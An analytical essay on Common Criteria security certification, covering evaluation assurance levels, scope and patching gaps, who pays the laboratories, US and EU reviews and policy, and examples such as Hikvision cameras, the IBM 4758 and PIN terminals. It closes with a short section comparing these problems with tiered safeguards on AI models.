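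Secure elements also compare well with ordinary chips. In 2020, Kraken Security Labs extracted the secrets from Trezor cryptocurrency wallets, which used a general-purpose microcontroller instead of a secure element. The lab needed about 15 minutes with the device and estimated that the equipment could be produced for about $75. EUCLEAK needs equipment that costs more than a hundred times as much, and it took far longer to develop.

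The need to pass AVA_VAN.5 probably explains part of this difference. Manufacturers know that laboratories will attack the physical chip, so they add defences that an ordinary microcontroller lacks. Here the high level improves the product more directly than in any case from the records of Windows or FortiOS, because people buy secure elements mainly for their defences against physical attack.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Secure elements perform a few simple functions and are rarely reachable from the internet, which would protect them at any assurance level. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, and independent researchers have few chips on which they can load their own keys, as Roche's search for a suitable card shows. A long interval before discovery may therefore mean that a flaw was hard to exploit or that few people could look for it.

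Researchers also have hardly any EAL1 or EAL2 smart cards to compare with higher-level ones, because 97% of certified cards are at EAL4 or above. They could in principle compare EAL4+ cards with EAL6+ cards, but many EAL4+ cards already include AVA_VAN.5, as EAL6 does. The record is consistent with a substantial benefit from testing chips against physical attacks, but it provides little evidence that moving a card from EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 to EAL6+ would make it safer.

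## Where the certificate and the attacked product part ways

A thorough evaluation protects customers only if they run the product that the laboratory examined, in the environment that the vendor assumed. Often they don't, because vendors decide which parts of a product the evaluators examine, customers choose other settings, and security patches replace the certified version. Vendors also choose and pay the laboratories, which may discourage evaluators from asking hard questions. A higher EAL gives evaluators more to examine, but it does little to solve most of these problems and can make some worse.

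### The vendor draws the boundary

In September 2018, the Norwegian scheme, SERTIT, certified two series of network cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision at EAL2+. Its certification report, *Hikvision Network Camera Series Firmware version V5.5.60* (2018), describes cameras on a local network with no connection to the internet or any other network. It also lists the assumption that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to that network.

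According to SERTIT, the evaluators did test the network interface, although Janovsky and colleagues inferred that they probably had not. The evaluators devised seven tests of their own, which focused on the encrypted connection, known weaknesses in the web interface and flaws typical of network cameras. The assumption did, however, allow them to dismiss any flaw that only a hostile computer on the camera's network could exploit.

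Many owners connect such cameras to the internet. Hikvision (2021) disclosed CVE-2021-36260 in September 2021, a flaw in the web server of many of its products with a severity score of 9.8. The server put outside text into a system command without checking it properly. An attacker who could reach the camera, through its own network or the internet, could take full control by sending one specially prepared message, without logging in. Rapid7 cites a count of about three million internet-facing Hikvision devices, though only some were affected models. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in January 2022, according to CIRCL's *KEV Entry CVE-2021-36260* (2022).

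Hikvision's advisory does not list the certified models, so it does not show that a certified camera had the flaw. But a camera with this flaw could have passed the 2018 evaluation, because the attack needs the access that the Security Target rules out.

Hikvision later moved up a level, announcing an EAL3+ certificate for nearly a hundred camera models (Hikvision, 2022). *EUCC Certification Report Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22* (Smithson, 2026) describes another for a newer series under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. The table compares the first and latest certificates.

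| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | EAL2+ | EAL3+ |
| Assumed network | Isolated from all other networks | Isolated by a firewall, gateway or other device |
| Interface and design evidence | Basic | Fuller |
| Vendor's tests | Evidence of what they cover | Adds a coverage analysis and tests of the design |
| Security of the development site | Not examined | Examined |
| Vulnerability analysis | AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.2 |
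| Requirements on the manuals and the Security Target | Standard | The same |

At the higher level, evaluators saw more of the design, but the cameras still had to be safe only on an isolated network. This is because the standard packages set the same requirements for the Security Target from EAL2 to EAL7. Evaluators check that the claims and assumptions are consistent with each other, not that the assumptions match how most customers use the product. A higher EAL therefore does not solve the scope problem. It may even encourage vendors to include less of the product in the evaluation, because they have to supply more evidence for every component they include.

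A top security rating can mean little if the evaluation leaves out an important part of the product. The IBM 4758, a device in which banks stored encryption keys, was the first product to reach level 4 of FIPS 140, the standard's highest level. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain how an attacker could extract its keys without disturbing the tamper-detecting mesh or the X-ray sensors. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the program that enforced the banks' rules for handling keys.

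That program used triple DES, which encrypts a message P with two 56-bit keys, L and R, as E_L(D_R(E_L(P))), where E encrypts and D decrypts. If L and R are equal, the decryption cancels the first encryption, leaving ordinary DES. An attacker can try all 2⁵⁶ DES keys, but not all 2¹¹² combinations of L and R. The device therefore did not allow the export of a full-strength key protected only by a single 56-bit key.

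The attacker got around this rule by having the device create two 56-bit keys and finding each by trial and error, which took two days in 2001. The device then let the attacker join the two into one triple DES key and treated it as full strength, although finding both halves had taken at most 2⁵⁷ attempts. The attacker could export the bank's other keys encrypted under this known key and decrypt them. Anderson and Fuloria add in *Certification and Evaluation* that most of IBM's customers had not known that the certification left out this software.

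Vendors can also narrow an evaluation by moving functions out of the product and into its operating environment. In Patel's example, a product leaves logins to a company's central user directory, so evaluators assume that login is secure instead of testing it. Each such step may be reasonable, but together they can leave little to evaluate.

Certification schemes and Protection Profiles limit the vendor's freedom to set the evaluation boundary more than a higher EAL does. Schemes sometimes object to the vendor's choice, and Patel found a Canadian Security Target whose revision history records that the vendor enlarged the boundary in response to the certifiers' comments. A Protection Profile can prescribe what the evaluation must include, but it can also leave gaps, as it did when the evaluation of Ivanti's VPN gateway excluded the VPN functions. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*,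 argues that companies often write profiles to cover what they can do easily.

### Settings that few customers use

Even a well-drawn boundary helps only if customers set the product up as the evaluators did. In the 2026 evaluation of the Hikvision cameras, the set-up included switching on "Enable Security Reinforce" in the advanced security menu. For the 2018 cameras, SERTIT warns customers never to use self-signed certificates, digital identity documents that a device issues to itself. A customer who skips such a step is using the certified camera in a configuration that was not evaluated.

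Patel describes from his own laboratory work how hard the manuals can be to follow. Steps are missing or out of order, and menus have since changed names. Evaluators sometimes have to reset the device to its factory settings and start again, even though they have the Security Target and the test plan. Some settings also disappear when the device restarts, so an administrator can follow every instruction correctly and still lose the certified configuration without warning.

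Many administrators never try to use the certified settings. Vendors usually put the instructions in a separate Common Criteria supplement, while administrators work from the ordinary manuals. Other administrators start with the certified settings but later depart from them, for example by allowing an outdated encryption method for one old computer or by forgetting to switch off a troubleshooting option.

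Patel concludes that where the supplement and the ordinary manuals differ, the certificate describes a configuration "almost nobody runs". He bases this on experience and gives no count of customers. Anderson and Fuloria cite an extreme case from the 1990s, when the evaluation of Windows NT covered only diskless workstations. In other cases, the certified settings may be close to what customers use.

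In 1970, before the Common Criteria existed, a US defence task force led by Willis Ware recommended checking a computer system's design, then checking each installation, including the procedures of the organisation that runs it, and repeating the checks periodically. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a Common Criteria certificate covers only the design. A higher EAL means a more thorough check of the design, but it still doesn't cover how customers set up the product.

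The two requirements on manuals are the same from EAL1 to EAL7, so a higher EAL does not solve this problem either. To address it, Patel proposes a command that shows an administrator whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Janovsky and colleagues report that some vendors already supply a tool for this. A vendor could add one at any level.

### Patches and the certified version

Hikvision's build numbers are dates, and they show that the firmware certified on 15 May 2026 dated from 13 May 2025. The certificate is valid for five years, and Hikvision has promised security support until June 2031. If the company releases a patch in that time, customers will either install it and no longer run the certified version, or keep running a product with a known flaw. Smithson records that Hikvision provided no policy for keeping the certificate up to date and that the section on patch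 management did not apply to the evaluation.

For most customers, it is easy to decide to install a patch that leaves a product outside its certification, because the patch matters more than the certificate. The decision is harder for an agency whose rules require certified products. Patel writes that such organisations end up with some patched machines that the certificate no longer covers, and others that are still certified but vulnerable.

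Schemes try to keep certificates current as products change by issuing maintenance updates. The vendor describes a change and its effects in an impact analysis report. If the change is minor, the scheme can extend the certificate to the new version without a new evaluation. A major change requires the laboratory to re-evaluate the product.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may reduce the assurance behind the certificate. Its examples include changes that fix an exploitable vulnerability. This is reasonable because a hurried fix to security software can introduce a new mistake, but the patches customers need most urgently then go through the slower recertification process.

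In the 25 maintenance updates that Janovsky and colleagues read, one vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and relied on the manual to keep it switched off. The rules allowed this, but it protects only customers who follow the manual. The vendor that took three years to fix three already public CVEs may have offered customers the fixes sooner, but the certified version contained known flaws throughout that time. When flaws were dismissed as out of scope, customers could not check why, because schemes do not publish the impact analysis reports.

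The researchers selected these updates because a vulnerability was involved, and they do not say how many of the 25 had no such problem. The findings therefore show what schemes have accepted but cannot be used to estimate how often maintenance fails. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that schemes publish the impact analysis reports and list the CVE number of every vulnerability considered.

A higher EAL has mixed effects here. If evaluators find more flaws before release, the vendor will need fewer patches. But at a higher EAL, each patch that requires re-evaluation affects more documents and tests, so returning to a certified version probably costs more at EAL5 than at EAL2. Vendors can add flaw remediation, which concerns patches, at any level. Both Hikvision certificates include it, but it does not add the corrected version to the certificate.

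An unchanged product can also become less secure as attackers learn new methods. Murdoch and colleagues suggested in 2012 that an advance in criminals' abilities should trigger a new evaluation. Under the EU regulation, a change in threats could now require a reassessment, and the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails. For the Hikvision cameras, however, Smithson leaves customers to decide how long they can wait before asking for a reassessment.

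Anderson argues that, with the spread of regular patching, assurance now depends less on a past test than on how long and how diligently the vendor will keep fixing the product. None of the seven standard packages measures that.

### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

The problems described so far would exist even if every laboratory did excellent work. Anderson and Fuloria, and later Murdoch and colleagues, argue that laboratories also have a reason to fall short of that.

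Anderson and Fuloria argue that buyers cannot measure security themselves, and illustrate the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer the average of $1,500, but the owners of reliable cars won't sell at that price. Soon almost every car for sale is a bad one, and the price falls towards $1,000. A trustworthy certificate would solve this problem by letting sellers of good products prove their quality.

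The next premise, that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, is documented. Smithson, for example, names Hikvision as both the developer of the cameras and the sponsor of their evaluation. Vendors want a certificate quickly and cheaply, so they have reason to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions. This gives laboratories competing for their business a reason to ask fewer.

The laboratory also suffers little if it misses a flaw, because the harm falls on the buyer or on someone who never chose the product, such as a bank's customer. The scheme could punish careless work by withdrawing a laboratory's licence, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of no case where it had. If all of this is right, standards should fall over time and the certificate should gradually stop separating good products from bad ones.

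The last step is the weakest, because few data show that standards have fallen. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business, but they would have an interest in saying so. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study of TRUSTe, a private seal for trustworthy websites, which found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen sites. Apparently, dishonest operators found it cheaper to buy the seal than to change their behaviour. The study shows that a certificate can attract dishonest customers, but unlike Common Criteria, TRUSTe checked websites and had no government scheme overseeing it.

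The best-known example in this debate is the terminal where shoppers enter their card's PIN. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the relevant Protection Profile required that tampering with one terminal cost an attacker at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues defeated one model, the Ingenico i3300, by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recording device. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

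This terminal was not certified, although Patel and others describe it as certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for APACS, the British banks' trade association, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. When the researchers complained, GCHQ, the agency then responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, replied that the terminals were only "evaluated" and not its concern.

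The case is weaker evidence against certification than it first appears, because the licensed laboratory passed an easily broken product without the usual checks on its work. Murdoch and colleagues say that skipping the government's review took away the pressure on the laboratory to do a good job.

Defenders of the system rely on these checks. Laboratories need accreditation, and the EU regulation lists the documents that set the conditions for it. A scheme reviews the laboratory's report before a certificate is issued. Reputation may also help, because certification reports normally name the laboratory, although this didn't happen with the PIN terminals.

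Each check has limits. The threat of losing a licence is less convincing when no licences have been withdrawn, though their absence could also mean that laboratories do good work or that schemes correct them privately. A scheme may also hesitate to criticise a laboratory it licensed. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours. The British government considered the French proposals insecure until an English laboratory approved a Protection Profile based on them. Challenging the profile would have meant questioning a British-licensed laboratory, and the government let it pass.

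The reviewer can also be a private company, such as TrustCB, which is licensed by the Dutch authorities and certified the Hikvision cameras in 2026. Reputation is a slow check on laboratories, because a missed flaw may become public only years later and outsiders cannot read the technical report to see whether the laboratory should have found it.

Government evaluation has drawbacks too. Under the American criteria of 1985, National Security Agency staff evaluated products, which removed the commercial conflict. But an evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products were out of date. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to bring in commercial laboratories, but suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory when other people have to rely on the result.

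There is little evidence on whether some laboratories or countries are stricter than others. Anderson writes that people in the industry consider Germany almost impossibly difficult, the Netherlands less so, and Spain and Hungary easy, and that an evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as in Hungary. He gives no data and adds that nobody within the system can say this publicly. He also co-wrote the two earlier papers, so the three works are not independent support for the argument.

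If Anderson's ranking is right, leniency cannot explain some of the worst failures. The German scheme certified Infineon's chips at high levels, but the evaluations missed the flaws behind both ROCA and EUCLEAK. They seem to have missed them more because new kinds of flaws are hard to find than because a laboratory wanted to please its customer.

Researchers could test for differences between laboratories more directly by comparing the later vulnerabilities in the products each one tested, since the sec-certs software already extracts laboratory names from the certification documents. The study would have to compare similar products, because a laboratory that mainly tests chips will have few CVEs among its products however lenient it is. Janovsky and colleagues do not report such a comparison, although they agree that payment by vendors creates a conflict of interest.

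At the top of the scale, a higher EAL probably reduces the problem somewhat. The EU sets minimum requirements for laboratories that evaluate smart cards and similar devices at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Anderson, usually a critic, writes that a committee of European intelligence agencies kept evaluations of such products honest for a while. There is less reason to expect a difference between EAL2 and EAL4. EAL4 prescribes more work for the laboratory, and prescribed work is harder to skip, but the vendor still pays the laboratory and has spent more by the time the verdict is due.

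### Checking the list against Patel's nine classes

Patel sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes, so that readers can check whether anything is missing. He does not say how often each occurs. His experience comes from one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, under a scheme that does not use EALs, so the last column of the table is based on the standard's requirements, not on his paper.

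| Class | What goes wrong | Effect of a higher EAL |
|---|---|---|
| E1, scoping | The boundary is too wide, too narrow or emptied by assumptions | None, or a smaller boundary |
| E2, profile conformance | The product lacks something its Protection Profile requires | None; the vendor must change the product or its claims |
| E3, requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its Security Target | Reduces it through more complete tests |
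| E4, assurance evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | Mixed; more evidence to check, and more that can be wrong |
| E5, cryptography | The vendor relies on a library or chip it does not fully understand | Reduces it, mainly once evaluators see source code |
| E6, functional testing | Evaluators test some functions much less than others | Reduces it |
| E7, vulnerability analysis | The search for unknown flaws is limited | Reduces it if the AVA_VAN grade rises |
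| E8, manuals | Customers do not reach the evaluated configuration | None |
| E9, later changes | Patches and new settings leave the certificate behind | Mixed; fewer patches, but costlier re-evaluation |

E2 to E4 mostly delay the evaluation, and they expose customers only if nobody notices them. Patel treats laboratory incentives as a cause of shallow work, so they are not a separate class.

Testing can also be thin inside the evaluated boundary, a problem separate from scope, settings, patches and payment (E5, E6). Patel explains that evaluators can easily test a device as a server because they control the computer that connects to it. Testing it as a client is harder because the device has to start the connection and may offer no convenient way to do so. Some failures are also hard to trigger. To check that a device shuts down when its source of random numbers breaks, evaluators may need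 a special version from the vendor, which differs slightly from the product customers buy.

Cryptographic requirements cause similar difficulties. A vendor may have to prove that the device erases its keys, even though flash memory can keep old copies where the software cannot reach them. The vendor may also have to explain how another company's chip produces random numbers when that company will not disclose the design.

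A higher EAL should help here, because the vendor's tests have to cover more and evaluators with access to source code can examine functions that are awkward to test from outside. But more complete tests of each function do not guarantee that anyone has tested how the functions work together, and Patel notes that the American profiles do not prescribe such tests either.

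## What official reviews found, and why the United States dropped the levels

Laboratories know how many flaws their evaluators find before the scheme issues a certificate, but public databases do not record this. Two official reviews of the US scheme, NIAP, asked participants about these flaws in 2006. Participants told both reviews that evaluations lead vendors to fix flaws, but neither review found data showing that certified products were safer in use. The United States later abandoned EALs and the EU kept graded certificates, but neither is known to have based its choice on how often attackers exploited products at different levels.

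### The audit by the Government Accountability Office

From July 2002, US agencies had to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. One critic, Eugene Spafford, who directed the CERIAS security research centre at Purdue University, told Congress that the Common Criteria could not ensure that the government got the software security it needed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Information Assurance* in 2006. Its staff surveyed 24 major agencies, all of which replied, and interviewed vendors, laboratories, industry groups and officials. They chose vendors that led their markets, and they looked at supporting documents but did not verify the agencies' answers. The report therefore mainly records what well-informed participants believed.

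Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits. Eleven said the evaluations helped them decide what to buy, and nine valued the documentation. The benefits GAO lists from the survey do not include a fall in successful attacks. Ten of the 18 also reported difficulties, and all ten complained that the evaluated products were not the latest versions.

Six of the seven vendors the auditors visited said evaluation had improved how they develop software. Laboratory staff said vendors often keep using the test methods and documentation they adopted to pass. If so, evaluation also improves vendors' uncertified products, and a study that compares a vendor's certified and uncertified products will underestimate the benefit.

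GAO nevertheless concluded that the programme's effectiveness "has not been measured or documented". The laboratories had records of findings, flaws and fixes, but NIAP had never collected them. NIAP officials said nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made this difficult. GAO replied that NIAP could publish summary figures without breaching those agreements, and recommended that it consider doing so.

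The Defense Department agreed and said that NIAP was already looking into such measures. It described their goal as demonstrating that evaluations improve products, which assumes that they do. A count of fixes would not prove this, because it also rises when vendors submit worse products. NIAP is not known to have published such figures regularly.

### How many flaws evaluators find

The few published figures come from officials' statements and one laboratory's own study. Nextgov's *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (2004) reports statistics that NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, presented at a conference. GAO adds estimates from NIAP officials and a laboratory. *Statistics of software vulnerability detection in certification testing* (Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, 2018) gives results from NPO Echelon, a Russian laboratory that tests products under Russia's certification rules but draws on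 the ISO version of the Common Criteria methodology.

| Who gave the figure | Products | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| NIAP's director, 2004 | Products evaluated in the US scheme | Exploitable flaws removed from 30%; security features added or extended in about 40% |
| NIAP officials, 2006 | Products evaluated in the US scheme | Software flaws in nearly all; two to three fixes per evaluation on average |
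| A US laboratory, 2006 | 90 | Flaws in the documentation of all 90 |
| NPO Echelon, 2016 to 2017 | 76 | 81 vulnerabilities in 26 products (34%) |

The two NIAP figures probably differ because the first counts only flaws that attackers could have exploited. NIAP had certified 127 products by February 2006, so two to three fixes per product would total roughly 250 to 380. That is a real benefit, but nobody has published how many of the fixes were for serious flaws. Vendors could also drop a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it, and customers would still receive the flaw.

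The Russian figures are the most specific. The developers confirmed all 81 vulnerabilities and took an average of three weeks to fix each one. Some products contained built-in accounts and master passwords disguised as debugging tools. The testers found most of the vulnerabilities by reading the documentation and considering known flaws in similar products, which suggests that testers can find many with fairly simple methods. But the researchers were describing their own laboratory's work, and many of the products came from Russian developers whose practices they considered less mature than those abroad.

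These figures are evidence that evaluation removes some flaws, but none is broken down by assurance level, so they cannot show whether evaluation at EAL4 removes more than evaluation at EAL2.

In a blog post titled Common Criteria, the security specialist Adam Shostack quotes Schaffer's estimates that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and an EAL4 evaluation $300,000 to $750,000. EAL4 therefore cost about three to four times as much. If 30% of EAL2 products had an exploitable flaw removed, evaluation cost about $330,000 to $570,000 per improved product. To match that at EAL4, evaluators would have had to remove exploitable flaws from at least 90% of products, or find more or worse flaws in each. This is possible, since EAL4 products included whole operating systems, but nobody outside the laboratories can check.

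Shostack objected that a vendor could instead spend $100,000 on three to six months of expert security review. He also dismissed Schaffer's statement that every evaluated product had been approved. Vendors can correct their product and try again until they pass, and only the final report is published. A 100% pass rate is therefore not evidence of good products or careless laboratories.

### What the Institute for Defense Analyses found

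The second review came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. A 2003 White House strategy had called for the review to determine whether NIAP was adequately addressing security flaws in commercial software. Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, drew on 45 interviews, a public forum and 76 written comments. They did not seek a statistically representative sample. Two of the eleven analysts also worked as validators, who check laboratories' work for NIAP.

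They mainly criticized the testing, which they described as minimal below EAL4. The scheme had no standard set of vulnerability tests, even for common products such as firewalls. No level required evaluators to scan the source code with automated tools, although such tools can detect many common programming errors. The criteria then in force made serious vulnerability testing a standard requirement only above EAL4.

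Few products reached those levels. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) counts 186 products certified in the United States, of which 90 were at EAL2, 33 at EAL3, 53 at EAL4 and only five higher. The standard package for the other 97% did not include the testing that the reviewers considered serious, though some vendors added it voluntarily, as Microsoft did for Windows XP.

Much of the extra work at higher levels went into documents instead. Vendors had to trace each security requirement through the design and, at the upper levels, into the code. Larsen and colleagues judged that this effort "rarely contributes to finding security flaws", and that vendors often wrote the documents long after finishing the product. If they were right, a vendor could pay for a much higher EAL without removing many more vulnerabilities, which would help explain the weak correlations in the sec-certs study. But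 the reviewers offered no counts to support this, and tracing requirements can reveal a missing security function, even if not a buffer overflow.

According to the review, a vendor whose product fails a test can either fix the product or reduce the claims in the Security Target, and experienced evaluators and validators said that reducing the claims was usually easier. Suppose a firewall fails a test of its defence against forged network addresses. If the vendor deletes that defence from the Security Target, the firewall can still receive an accurate certificate at the same EAL without being any safer. A vendor who claims conformance to a Protection Profile cannot do this without giving up that conformance claim.

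Buyers often did not notice such differences. In seven of the interviews, people said that most Defense Department buyers treated the certificate as essential regardless of the protection the product offered. Larsen and colleagues found that certificates did not show how much security a product provided or what it was suitable for, and that the accompanying reports were too technical for most consumers.

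The reviewers could not calculate a return on investment because laboratories treated the cost of an evaluation as confidential, and nobody tracked the value of the information that certified products protected or the losses from breaches. The reviewers did note that no vendor or insurer had begun to offer warranties on evaluated products, so either customers would not pay for them or insurers did not think that evaluation reduced the risk enough. The lack of warranties is weak evidence, since few software vendors of any kind accept liability for security flaws.

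Larsen and colleagues still recommended keeping the programme and restoring its original scope, including research into better tools and measures. They had found no alternative that was clearly and measurably better.

### What vendors and critics said

Participants disagreed about whether evaluation made products more secure. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at Symantec, told Route Fifty that his company was "just going through the motions". Alan Paller, of the security training organisation SANS, said that laboratories tested the paperwork and that vendors should spend the money improving the product. According to Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, a commentator named Smith held that evaluation does produce more secure products, but that vendors reasonably ask whether it is the best use of their money.

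Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, told Route Fifty that the scheme had no feedback loop, so nobody could learn which requirements worked. On the evidence so far, he considered evaluation a waste of resources, but he said he would be "extremely happy to see evidence to the contrary". The laboratories' nondisclosure agreements made such evidence hard to find.

### From levels to Protection Profiles

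NIAP first became more selective about levels. From October 2007, it accepted only products that followed a US government Protection Profile or aimed for EAL4 or above, and NIAP (2008) announced that this policy would continue. A vendor with an EAL2 product and no suitable profile therefore had to turn to another country's scheme.

Vendors give different dates for when the United States dropped the levels. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* says that NIAP moved to Protection Profiles in October 2009, while Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* says that NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013. These dates are probably the beginning and end of a gradual change.

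NIAP now requires exact conformance, which means that the Security Target must contain every mandatory requirement in the profile and may add only those that the profile lists as options. The formal rules, first issued in May 2017, are in Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited. The profile also prescribes how the laboratory tests each requirement. In Larsen and colleagues' interviews, 20 people asked for profiles that define the testing, and 20 wanted conformance to a profile to be compulsory.

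Exact conformance requires the vendors of the two firewalls with the same EAL to make the same basic claims. It also prevents a vendor from deleting a claim after a failed test. According to *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, a blog post by the evaluation laboratory atsec, NIAP has also begun to insist that vendors use the profiles that cover a product's core functionality, the main purpose for which they market it. Such a rule should prevent cases like Ivanti's VPN gateway, which was certified twice without its VPN functions.

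NIAP argues in general terms that the profiles make evaluations achievable, repeatable and testable. Forum Systems attributes the move to profiles to vendors who drew narrow evaluation boundaries, obtained a high EAL and advertised it without mentioning what the laboratory had left out, which gave buyers a false sense of security. Black Box adds that products at the same level were hard to compare. Both companies sell certified products and had no part in the decision, so their accounts are only secondary evidence of NIAP's motives.

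In a related decision, NSA, which runs NIAP, retired its profile for separation kernels, small operating systems that isolate programs from one another. INTEGRITY-178B, one such system, received its EAL6+ certificate under this profile. NSA's official explanation, *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, cites difficulties with keeping the assurance up to date, and with scalability, cost and complexity, when vendors applied the profile to complex commodity platforms. It does not say that attackers had broken certified products or that high levels had failed to prevent attacks.

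NIAP also had a practical reason to want simpler evaluations. According to GAO, the number of products under evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006, while NIAP lost about ten validators in one year. A new validator needed one to two years of training. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reports that John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, thought the process was often too slow for defence and intelligence agencies.

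The change has probably made US evaluations more consistent but shallower. Barabanov and colleagues read 33 NIAP reports from 2016 and 2017, 28 of them on network devices. The laboratories searched public databases in every evaluation and fuzz-tested all the network devices. But they ran further penetration tests in only half of the evaluations, and most of those tests were standard, such as scanning for open network ports. Only one report described tests based on weaknesses suggested by the vendor's design evidence. A vendor who wants a deeper search cannot add it to an exact-conformance certificate unless the profile offers it as an option.

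In May 2025, NIAP tightened its rules on publicly known flaws. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* explains that evaluators must now use certain search terms, and that a "crucial" security-relevant vulnerability can keep a product off NIAP's list. This addresses the concern raised by the first Ivanti certificate but does not help evaluators find unknown flaws.

### What other countries accept

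The 2014 recognition arrangement reduced the value of higher levels abroad. In 2006, countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Under the new arrangement, they accept them only up to EAL2, optionally with flaw remediation, unless the product conforms to a collaborative Protection Profile. International groups of vendors, laboratories and government experts write these profiles, which may include assurance requirements up to EAL4.

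For example, if Germany certifies a firewall at EAL4 without such a profile, the arrangement now obliges Canada to recognise the certificate only up to EAL2. The vendor can still advertise EAL4, and a Canadian buyer may still value it, but a vendor who had chosen EAL4 mainly to sell in many countries lost that reason to pay for it.

This complicates any comparison of products certified before and after 2014. Vendors who kept choosing EAL4 were probably those whose customers asked for it, so a change in their products' vulnerability record could reflect which vendors remained.

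### Why the EU kept tiers

EUCC, the EU scheme under which Hikvision's newer cameras were certified, has operated since February 2025. European countries had long accepted one another's highest-level certificates for smart cards and similar devices, and EUCC kept that arrangement. A product's AVA_VAN grade determines which of EUCC's two tiers, "substantial" or "high", it receives.

| Standard package | AVA_VAN grade | Accepted worldwide without a collaborative profile | EUCC tier |
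|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 1 | Yes | Substantial |
| EAL2 | 2 | Yes | Substantial |
| EAL3 | 2 | Only the EAL2 requirements | Substantial |
| EAL4 | 3 | Only the EAL2 requirements | High |
| EAL5 | 4 | Only the EAL2 requirements | High |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | 5 | Only the EAL2 requirements | High |

The tiers reflect the strength of the attacker that a product must withstand, not the amount of evaluation work. Hikvision's move from EAL2+ to EAL3+ would not have changed its tier, because the vulnerability analysis stayed at AVA_VAN.2. Attacker strength is a more sensible basis for predicting attacks than the EAL, but the "high" tier still includes both a firewall with AVA_VAN.3 and a bank card with AVA_VAN.5. EUCC normally reserves the top two AVA_VAN grades for certain product types, such as smart cards, for which evaluators have agreed detailed methods.

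The US and EU choices also suit different products, which makes both defensible. NIAP mostly certifies software and network equipment for government buyers, who need comparable products quickly. European schemes certify most of the world's secure chips. Laboratories have well-developed physical attacks on these chips, and buyers demand resistance to them. But neither NIAP nor the European Commission is known to have published a comparison of how often products certified at different levels were later exploited, and the GAO and IDA reviews suggest that NIAP had no such data in 2006.

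### What EU reporting could reveal

EUCC requires certificate holders to accept vulnerability reports and analyse how each vulnerability affects the certified product. Where appropriate, the holder must recalculate the attack potential and compare it with the product's AVA_VAN grade. If the flaw probably means that the product no longer meets its certificate, the holder must report this to the certification body and propose a remedy. Component makers must also warn the holders of certificates that depend on their components. Such a duty could have helped Estonia, whose government learned late that ROCA affected its identity cards.

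The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, whether or not the products are certified. Manufacturers must send a national incident response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and also covers products sold before then. Most of the Act's other requirements apply only from December 2027.

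Together, these rules could provide much of the information researchers have lacked. A report under the Act would identify an exploited product, and the EUCC analysis would show whether the flaw lay inside the evaluated boundary and how difficult the attack was. Researchers now have to piece this together from advisories and Security Targets, as with FortiOS and Ivanti. ENISA could publish the number of exploited products in each tier and at each AVA_VAN grade without naming the vendors, much as GAO suggested in 2006 for laboratory findings.

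The rules don't require ENISA to do so. The reports are largely confidential, and under the Act the agency has to produce only a general report on trends every two years, the first due by September 2028. Manufacturers can report only the attacks they know about. To calculate rates, researchers would also need to know how many copies of each product are in use and how many are exposed to the internet, and neither set of rules requires vendors to publish those numbers.

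## What carries over to tiered safeguards on AI models

Leading AI developers also use tiers, with stronger safeguards required for models that could help someone cause more harm. Researchers have separately proposed assurance levels for AI audits that resemble EALs. The Common Criteria's problems with scope, changing versions and assessors' independence all recur with AI models. But a company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and fix a weakness for every user at once, which no firewall vendor can do.

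### How developers tie safeguards to capability

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, this requirement starts during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

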